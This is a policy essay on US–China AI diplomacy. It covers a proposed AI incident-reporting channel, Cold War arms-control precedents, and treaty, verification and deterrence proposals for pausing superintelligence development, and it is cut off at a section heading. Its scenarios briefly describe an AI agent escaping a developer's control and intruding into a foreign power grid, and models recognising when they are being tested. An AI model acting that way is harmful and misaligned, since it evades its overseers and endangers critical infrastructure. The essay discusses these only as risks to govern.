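On 20 September Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York, mainly to discuss trade. Afterward Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results.

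*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI agreement seventh. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it uses Trump's term "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to adopt that term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

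The two sides' accounts of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ in a more important way. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's account, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Nothing in the full Chinese-language version refers to military AI.

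| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | Fact sheet silent on AI; Bessent announced a protocol on nonstate actors | Foreign ministry confirmed a dialogue four days after the summit |
| Washington, September | "Super intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November; incident channel | AI dialogue, next exchange in November; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent said humans must be involved in major military operations | Xi said AI must stay under human control |

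Bessent may have described a private agreement that China preferred not to publish, or he may have read a specific promise into a general remark. Even his version doesn't define "major" or "involved", so an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets chosen by software might count as involved. An outsider also can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a human, and an army could change that with an update. Automating conventional combat, unlike automating a nuclear launch, could bring a real advantage in speed, so this promise would need more trust than the one in Lima. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the promise would work.

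The dialogue has produced little so far. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's September text mentions only "risks and benefits". A week after Bessent's statement, the governments still had not announced a separate date for the November exchange, and China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one. The leaders agreed there to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

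The Geneva problem could also return in a new form, because Bessent and He, who lead the trade talks, have handled much of the AI diplomacy. They have more authority than the Geneva delegates, but they'll need specialists with them and may be tempted to trade AI safety against tariffs.

### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an intrusion coming from American servers, and their government has to decide whether it is an accident or an attack.

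A warning from Washington would help, but a channel that reports only some accidents can make the others look more like attacks. Suppose nine in ten such intrusions are accidents, and Washington promptly reports six of the nine. Beijing can worry less about those six, but of the four unreported intrusions, three are accidents and one is an attack. The chance that an unreported intrusion is an attack has risen from one in ten to one in four. An attacker could also pass off an attack as an accident, so a warning has to contain enough detail for the other side to check it.

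The governments therefore need a threshold for reporting incidents. If it is too low, important warnings will get lost among trivial ones. It should depend on facts that a developer can establish within hours, such as whether an agent has entered a foreign computer system without permission. The agent's motive and the full damage may take weeks to work out.

Each side also needs named people on duty at all hours, with the authority to send a warning and the knowledge to understand one. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Norway had told Russia's foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews.

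The people on duty must be able to tell that a warning is genuine. AI can imitate an official's voice, and an AI agent loose in a government network might be able to send email from it. A separate line with codes the two sides have exchanged in person would be safer. Washington and Moscow made a similar arrangement for their 1963 hotline.

A modest duty to reply might require the receiving side to acknowledge a warning within an hour and say within a day whether the incident has affected its own systems. Without a reply, the sender can't know whether the warning has calmed the other side.

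Finally, the sender needs some protection for what it discloses. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help the other government attack every company that runs the same model. The sender could not check a promise not to misuse the account, so the first warning should contain only what the victim needs, such as which servers the agent is using and how to block them.

As of 17 November, the public texts did not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also don't mention authentication or protection for disclosures. The governments may have settled some of this privately, and they should keep any authentication codes secret. But developers will have to know the reporting threshold, because they will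 usually be the first to see an incident.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. An accidental explosion or a false radar warning could look like the start of a war. On 30 September 1971 they signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. It required each country to notify the other immediately of certain events, but it provided for no inspectors or penalties.

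| | US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | US–China channel, public texts of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to report | A possible unauthorized or accidental detonation, unidentified objects on warning radar, interference with warning systems | "AI incidents", undefined |
| When | Immediately, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war | Bessent expects swift notice; the September texts set no deadline |
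| Advance notice | Missile launches beyond national territory toward the other side | None |
| How | Mainly the existing hotline | A new channel, not yet described |
| Duty to reply | None, but either side may ask for information | None stated |
| Protection for disclosures | None | None stated |

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union left some questions open, but it specified which events officers should report. Each government also promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In 1985 the two governments clarified that the agreement covered nuclear incidents caused by terrorists and other unauthorized groups. An AI channel would need a similar rule, since a criminal in a third country could use an American model to attack China or a Chinese model to attack the United States.

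There is some evidence that such warnings work between enemies. When a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda in October 1986, Gorbachev told Reagan within about a day. He may have been responding to the criticism he had faced over Chernobyl as much as to the agreement, and the US Navy would probably have noticed the burning submarine anyway.

The AI version is harder because private companies run most frontier models, whereas governments own their nuclear weapons and hear about accidents from their own officers. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that a developer hasn't yet found or reported. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach and weeks more to report it. If a Chinese agency had traced a similar intrusion in the first week and called Washington, officials there would have truthfully said they knew nothing about it, and they would have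 sounded as if they were lying. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement is a key element the proposal lacks.

### Calls that China did not take

Improving a crisis hotline does not help if nobody answers it. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, killing three people. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for nearly a week, although the two countries had agreed on a presidential hotline the year before. In April 2001, after a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, American officials again spent hours trying to get through.

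The two defence ministries got their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 the US defence secretary asked for a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence ministry refused, saying that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere.

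China has also suspended whole channels of communication to show displeasure. It cut off several kinds of military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

American officials tend to treat a crisis line as a safety measure that should work especially when relations are bad, while Chinese officials have often treated contact as dependent on good relations. Chinese officials also argue that most military incidents happen because American ships and aircraft come so close to China, and that a dependable crisis line might encourage them to come closer. Some calls probably go unanswered simply because Chinese officers do not want to speak before the political leadership has decided what to say.

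AI warnings might be answered more readily than calls between defence ministers, because a country whose power grid is failing has a strong reason to respond. But if an American AI agent had caused the failure, China would be the injured party, as it was in 1999, and its leaders might again want to show anger before they talked. Technical staff with standing permission to acknowledge a warning could exchange facts in the meantime. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's foreign ministry, and that memorandum could also include a rule granting this permission.

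### Chips, copying and Mythos

The governments building this channel are also trying hard to hold each other back or catch up. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China was ordering few of them while it built up its own suppliers.

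US export controls make a sudden Chinese advance in AI less likely, which should make Washington less afraid to hold back its own development. But they also weaken Beijing's trust, because they look like proof that the United States wants to stay ahead permanently, whatever it says about shared risks.

Washington has its own grievance about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company can send another developer's model a very large number of questions and train on the replies without stealing the model's weights. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation "groundless". Developers commonly distil their own models, so the dispute is over whose answers a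 company may use and how it gets them.

An earlier promise not to steal trade secrets is a mixed precedent. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal such secrets for commercial gain, and they set up a hotline for cybercrime cases. Chinese intrusions fell, but the security firm FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. Washington had also been threatening sanctions. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

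Restrictions on access to Anthropic's Mythos model add to the distrust. Anthropic shares the model with selected organizations so that they can repair their software before attackers find the flaws. By July the programme had reached 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the American government limited foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a more restricted related model. It has since lifted its limits on foreign access to Fable 5, but only approved American users may use the newer Mythos 5.

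Anthropic and the US government have an understandable reason for this, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. But it leaves Chinese hospitals and banks exposed to attacks through flaws that American ones may already have fixed, and any criminal who exploits those flaws could do damage abroad too. Sharing the flaws rather than the model would avoid part of the problem. Anthropic could tell the maker of a widely used program what to fix, and Chinese users would get the repair along with everyone else.

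Each side also suspects the other of using safety concerns as a ploy. In September Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help America win it. ChinaTechNews reported that the rhetoric had cooled by the time the two governments announced their dialogue.

### What the talks should be for

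MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest dialogue in which government specialists meet regularly to compare how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, and how they prevent failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for the other's restraint. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action. Each government adopts a safety measure because it is useful at home, so it loses nothing if the other ignores it.

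Parallel action can work between countries that don't trust each other because it covers only the steps that each would take alone, but this also limits what it can achieve. It won't lead a government to delay a valuable model if that government fears its rival won't do the same. Talks could still help indirectly if a government learned something from them that made it see a mutual race as more dangerous.

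MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude chip controls, access to American models and pressure over open models from the agenda. Chinese companies let anyone download almost all of their models, and Beijing would see a demand to stop as an attempt to hold its industry back. But Bessent said in May that the purpose of the talks was to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, and anyone can run a model they have downloaded. The two sides can work together to make open models harder to misuse, as MacCarthy and Schonander suggest, though nobody has solved that problem.

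Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants the talks to lead to agreements that would probably hold back Chinese AI development somewhat and also set modest limits on American capabilities. He would tighten export controls at the same time to keep the largest possible American lead, and he thinks this wouldn't rule out cooperation on safety. A strong lead might give Washington something to bargain with and make a small concession easier to accept. But Beijing would be agreeing to limits while it was behind. Brazil refused Argentina's inspections while it was behind, and accepted them only after it could enrich uranium too.

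The lead may also shrink. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) cites analysts who expect China's AI industry to stop being short of computing power in 24 to 36 months. Bessent, however, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If the analysts are right, McGuire's bargain would have to come soon.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes something between exchanging methods and limiting development. He thinks the two governments could set up a way to manage crises and define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to the incident channel, which is part of what Triolo proposed, but they have announced no red lines.

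Experts also disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replied in effect that a warning system doesn't need strategic trust, only for both sides to accept that they are vulnerable. Sun's view is more convincing for warnings about accidents, because they help the sender as well as the receiver. Chen's is more convincing for limits on development, because a side that complies can lose a great deal if the other cheats.

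Other Americans fear that China would use talks to catch up, either by learning valuable methods from American experts or by persuading Washington to slow down while Chinese companies kept going. Such fears can do damage whether or not anything has leaked, as when the Los Alamos exchanges ended in 1999 after accusations of Chinese spying. Harding objects instead that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce are unlikely to constrain China. He wants Washington to judge Beijing by whether it keeps earlier promises, and cites slow soybean purchases as a sign that China may not be keeping its May promise to buy American farm goods.

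Harding's objection is strong against an unverified promise to hold back, but weaker against a warning channel, which can be useful even if China never slows down. Whether talks would help China catch up depends on what the experts share.

### What rivals can share at low risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses whether cooperation in each research area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

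Verification research might produce a way for a data centre's operator to prove that its chips ran only the training it declared. Such a method would do little to make models more capable. Both countries would have to understand it before either relied on it, so it would not work if kept secret. Researchers can develop it on test equipment and toy models, so foreign experts would not need access to real data centres.

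A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as the steps a developer should take when a model fails a safety test. It can be useful without revealing how anyone built the model. A common scale for AI incidents would also be a protocol and would give the new channel the threshold it lacks.

The same three questions can sort the other subjects that officials and experts have proposed for the talks.

| Subject | What a rival might gain | Safer version |
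| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident definitions and reporting forms | Very little | Publish them |
| Ways to verify training | Knowledge of the method's weak points | Work on test equipment that both sides can inspect |
| Tests for weapons knowledge | Hints about making weapons, and a view of the other's best models | Share how to run a test but not its questions or results |
| Methods for controlling models | More reliable models for military use | Share methods that developers have already published |
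| Software flaws that AI finds | A way to attack anyone who hasn't fixed them | Tell the software's maker first |

Bessent's plan to exchange model-testing practices therefore needs care. The two sides could discuss how many attempts a tester should make, or how to tell when a model has recognized a test, without handing over a list of questions about pathogens. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggested starting with limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details.

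Low-risk sharing is useful because it lets scientists start work on verification methods before their governments have agreed on any limit. A government that doubts the other's word will need those methods before it can accept a limit. The sharing won't prove that either government is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy government could also share at little risk.

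## Proposals that begin with openness and add verification

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers one detailed plan for how two rivals could move from low-risk sharing to strict limits on AI. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that neither government wants this yet, so they also sketch six stages that might lead the two to an agreement. They call these stages a hypothetical pathway, not a recommendation.

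### The six stages

In the first stage, the two leaders issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use it to attack power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both governments start tracking chips, disclose a little of what they find and begin research on verification. Either side could reverse all of this in a day, so it requires almost no trust and creates little. The promise about cyberattacks might create more if it lasted, because each country would notice an attack on its own grid, though it might struggle to prove who did it.

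The second stage adds secure lines between senior officials and a confidential yearly exchange of data. Each government describes its most consequential AI systems and gives the location and capacity of its data centres, but does not share model weights or algorithms. It also announces large training runs in advance, much as European states announce military exercises. Each side has to trust the other not to use the list of data centres as a list of targets. Each side can check the other's list against satellite images, and has some reason to trust a rival whose lists keep matching. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 belongs to this stage, but their published texts do not provide for notice of training runs.

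In the third stage, the governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing. Foreign specialists may now come close to working hardware, so each side must trust them not to steal designs. Successful tests could show doubters that checking is possible, as the American seismometers did in Kazakhstan.

The treaty takes effect in the fourth stage. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, has to keep them in a monitored building. The agreement then relies mainly on inspection and penalties, but each side still has to believe that the inspectors know about nearly all the chips. Years of clean inspections could strengthen that belief.

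The fifth stage is a long period of research on controlling superintelligence and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. In the sixth and last stage, the world builds superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues describe this stage in a single sentence, although it probably needs the most trust, because whoever controlled the first such system might no longer need to keep any agreement.

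The plan's weakest point is the move from exchanging data to accepting limits. The second stage requires very little of each government, while the fourth would require it to give up its frontier AI industry. Europe had weak notice rules for ten years but got inspections only after Moscow changed its policy. Scher and colleagues similarly expect leaders to act only once they understand the danger. The early stages could make a strict agreement much quicker to set up at that point, but they probably won't make leaders want one.

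### What inspectors could find

Larger groups of chips can break the limit faster and are easier to find, so Scher and colleagues would register the largest groups first.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Time to reach the banned size | Registered by | Useful ways for other countries to find them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
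| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, informers |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, informers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, informers |

Ten thousand H100 chips draw seven megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect their heat. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption. A hundred chips fit in an ordinary server room, so finding them depends on paperwork and people. The paperwork already has a large gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

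Inspectors who found the chips would still have to distinguish running an existing model, which the treaty allows, from training a new one. They would probably need continuous physical access at first, because methods for checking chips remotely are immature.

Research is much harder to check than hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that takes 16 chips two years today would take the same chips less than three months if it started two years from now. The draft therefore bans research that advances general AI, and inspectors would enforce the ban partly by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. Enforcement is easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a few of them working on a good idea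 with a small, legal set of chips would leave little evidence for inspectors to find.

Another gap in the draft is that either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of itself. Any party can request one, and the host must open the site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council agrees by consensus. Those two countries are the council's first members. Each would still monitor compliance through its own intelligence services and receive all the data that the treaty's technical staff collect. A blocked inspection would also arouse suspicion, though Russia's refusals before 2022 show how hard a refusal is to interpret.

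### How growth in computing shortens an agreement

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models what happens if two countries stop developing AI but keep buying chips. The gap between their best models stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the more computing power a country that secretly resumed work would have, and the faster it could close the gap. The paper calculates when the other country would no longer have enough time to respond.

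In his main example, one country is six months behind the other and computing power doubles every six months. If the trailing country cheats on the first day of a pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months.

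Gan's payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 2.5, T = 3.2, P = 1 and S = 0.6 in the notation used earlier. If the honest country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development too, and the cheat gets P instead of T. If the chance of timely discovery is d, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2d on average. Honesty yields 2.5, so d has to be at least about 32% to deter cheating.

Keeping d at 32% costs more as the time for discovery shrinks, because inspectors have to find the same violation faster. Each country gains 1.5 (R − P) from the agreement compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. In the example, the cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause.

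| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The country behind has as much computing as the leader | Never holds |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, although in his simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it resumes. In another respect, the dates may be too generous. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and a government that feared conquest would want a higher chance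 of catching cheaters.

The mechanism matters more than the dates, since some plans call for long pauses. Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan discusses, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Limiting the total number of chips would address the problem directly, but Gan takes growth in computing as given. Scher and colleagues would track new chips and put them in monitored buildings without stopping their production.

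Gan's results also show that the danger persuading governments to sign can leave them unwilling to respond when someone cheats. In his game, the only penalty for cheating is that the honest country resumes the race. When he sets the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to resume isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly. At the standard cost of monitoring, the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

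### Sudden defection

A country could also abandon an agreement openly. As Aarne and Petrie noted, chips that only report what they do would then let both sides race at full speed. Chips that enforce the rules would slow the exit, because they would accept new rules only when several governments had signed them. A country that wanted to leave would first have to build other chips, which would give its rivals time to react.

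Aarne and Petrie still expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable, because a country that secretly defeated chips designed to enforce the rules would gain a bigger lead. It could even refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw it was exploiting. They would change their view if a few hours of forbidden computing could win a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 they did not find that plausible.

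They also discuss a quieter kind of cheating, where a government claims to have lost some chips. If every chip needed a regularly renewed licence to run, the other parties could refuse to renew the missing chips' licences. That would ease suspicion of a government that had really lost its chips and stop a dishonest one from using them. A country caught with a secret data centre could try to rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time, though its rivals would still wonder whether it had another.

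### When a moratorium is in each country's interest

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad losing control of superintelligence must seem before a country prefers a pause. In their model, winning the race safely is worth 1, and a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. C is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable countries.

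| Case | Both race | Each pauses if the other does | Each pauses whatever the other does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The loser gets nothing | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, and the outcome is less predictable | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| The loser gets 0.3 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

Trust matters only in the middle range, where each country would pause if it expected the other to. Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser of the race lowers both thresholds, so it could make a pause possible even if nobody became more afraid. Unpredictability has a similar effect because it makes extra speed less likely to decide who wins.

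Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. The polls still support this view, but the evidence from governments has since weakened. Later summit declarations dropped the warnings, and President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction. The model also leaves out secret cheating. A country with C at 3 would join a pause if it could see that its rival was complying, but might not if it had to trust its rival to comply.

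### Showing that a lead will not be used for conquest

Katzke and Futerman warn that a country that expects its rival to win may consider attacking before the rival finishes. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy.

Most costly signals fail to prove good intentions. If the United States spent a fortune to show that it meant no harm, an aggressive American government would have spent it too, because it also wants to avoid being attacked and has even more to gain by waiting. A public promise helps only if breaking it would hurt the government more than conquest would benefit it. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. The officials who made the promise might also have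 left office, or changed their minds once they had the power.

Collateral works better because the United States would lose it only by breaking its word. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might be worth little compared with world domination, and a country that could conquer its rivals might also be able to take the chips back.

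The most convincing signal would make conquest impossible. For example, engineers could build weapons that fire only after an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help with a first strike. But rivals would have to check that no weapons or systems without these limits existed, and developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. Patell and Guest call such ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. For now, they suggest weaker steps, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that models are trained to follow.

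Weak steps may be enough to prevent an attack, because the rival doesn't need to be certain that it is safe. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival attacks if the chance of conquest multiplied by the harm from conquest exceeds the harm from a war. If conquest would be five times as bad as war, it attacks when it puts the chance of conquest above 20%. The rival might see a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it for conquest, which multiply to 21.6%. Reassurance that lowered only the last figure to 50% would reduce the total to 18% and prevent the attack.

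### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that great powers will hold back out of trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that the threat of sabotage can stop any of them from racing to superintelligence alone. A state that saw a rival nearing a decisive lead could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then hack the power supply of its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

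This kind of deterrence has several advantages. It needs no treaty and survives a change of government. Large data centres are fragile and hard to hide, so attacking one costs far less than building one, and the attacker only has to delay the project. In the earlier game, the threat lowers T, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. It might also encourage openness, because a government with a harmless data centre would want to prove it was harmless before someone attacked it.

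Critics worry most about escalation. An attacker has to judge when a rival is too close to superintelligence, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted the way missiles can and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong. A state could therefore bomb a project that was years from success. Starting with covert sabotage is safer, but it may not deter anyone, since the victim could mistake it for a software fault. A victim that did recognize the sabotage might fear that the same hackers had reached its nuclear command systems. The threat of attack also gives governments a reason to bury their data centres and keep the sites' locations out of any exchange of data.

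### Penalties against a great power

An agreement could instead set out penalties in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has at least six makers. Like the trade rules in the ozone treaty, the import restriction would put strong pressure on most countries. It would put little pressure on the United States, which with its allies controls much of the supply, and less and less pressure on China as it builds its own chip industry.

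Scher and colleagues go further, proposing a treaty that would let any party use sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes to stop a project aimed at superintelligence. To leave, a party would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and others could still attack it afterwards if it resumed dangerous work.

Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which they also discuss, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not make it stop. The draft tries to make force safe between great powers by requiring every party to promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. The treaty's harshest penalty would therefore depend on trust when trust was lowest, because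 the United States or China would have to keep that promise just after losing a data centre to the other's missiles.

Scher and colleagues mention an alternative they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Either country could then punish a breach without an outside enforcer or an airstrike. But each would have to trust the other not to use the switches in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

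## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases, from the Cold War agreements to the current talks between Washington and Beijing.

| Case | What the parties shared | Who could check it | What a breach cost | Did they already want restraint? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States and Soviet Union | Missile lists, seismic data | Each other's inspectors, satellites | The other side could rearm | Both did by 1987 | Deep cuts; INF Treaty ended in 2019 |
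| Military exercises in Europe | Dates, troop numbers, force data | Other members' observers and inspectors | No set penalty | Yes in 1986; Russia later did not | Worked for years, then decayed |
| Argentina and Brazil | Accounts of nuclear material | Each other's inspectors, later the IAEA | Possible referral to the UN Security Council | Largely | Inspections continue |
| Biological weapons | Yearly declarations | Nobody | Very little | Most did; the Soviet Union did not | Ban survives; a huge secret programme went unproved for years |
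| Nuclear power | Accident reports, peer reviews | Other operators | In the United States, dearer insurance or closure | Yes | Safer American plants; Fukushima missed |
| Scientific panels | Joint assessments | Other scientists; instruments for ozone | Loss of trade for ozone; nothing for AI | Partly for ozone | CFCs nearly gone; no AI limits |
| AI summits and the UN | Declarations | Nobody | Nothing | They disagreed | More signatures, weaker texts |
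| AI companies | Safety policies, warnings, some test results | Evaluators the companies admit | Bad publicity, small fines | Only if rivals joined in | Warnings shared; pause pledges loosened |
| United States and China | A promise to warn of AI incidents | Nobody yet | Nothing stated | On accidents, but not on development | Channel agreed, details unpublished |

Most of the agreements that held were between parties that already wanted restraint. Judgments about what the parties wanted are somewhat doubtful, though, because anyone who knows how a case ended is tempted to infer the motives from the result. The Soviet Union looked like a willing member of the ban on biological weapons until a defector described its weapons programme.

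### Conditions that recur

The United States had already given up biological weapons when it signed the ban on them, and neither Argentina nor Brazil urgently wanted a nuclear bomb. But the ozone treaty shows that countries can agree to restraint they didn't initially want. European companies wanted to keep exporting CFCs, and China and India stayed out until the other parties agreed to help pay for substitutes. That help cost far less than the United States or China expects to gain from AI.

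In most of the successes, outsiders could also see a breach early enough to respond. Inspectors lived at the gates of missile plants, and air samples exposed the illegal CFC-11. The exception is the large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons that Bush and then Gorbachev announced in autumn 1991, with no arrangement for checking them.

American utilities listened to their inspectors partly because a regulator could close a plant and an insurer could raise premiums. The Stockholm Document on military exercises set no penalty for a breach, but states complied with it for years, which suggests that an agreement can work without one.

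Countries that are behind dislike agreements that would keep them there. Brazil refused inspections until it could enrich uranium as Argentina did. The INF Treaty doesn't fit this pattern, because the Soviet Union had the larger force and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

A government also has to control the people who do the dangerous work. Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had built germ weapons, but he never got its main military laboratories opened to foreign visitors. In the CFC-11 case, Chinese factories apparently broke the rules without their government's approval, but the treaty survived because other countries could show Beijing where the gas was coming from.

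Useful cooperation usually took years to develop, but patience alone wasn't enough. The follow-up meetings to the Helsinki agreement kept negotiations going until Gorbachev was ready to use them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have held review conferences since 1980, but the convention still has no inspectors.

Three of these exceptions (the 1991 cuts, the Stockholm Document and the INF Treaty) date from Gorbachev's time in power. They may only show how much became possible once Moscow had changed its policy.

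### Do treaties need penalties?

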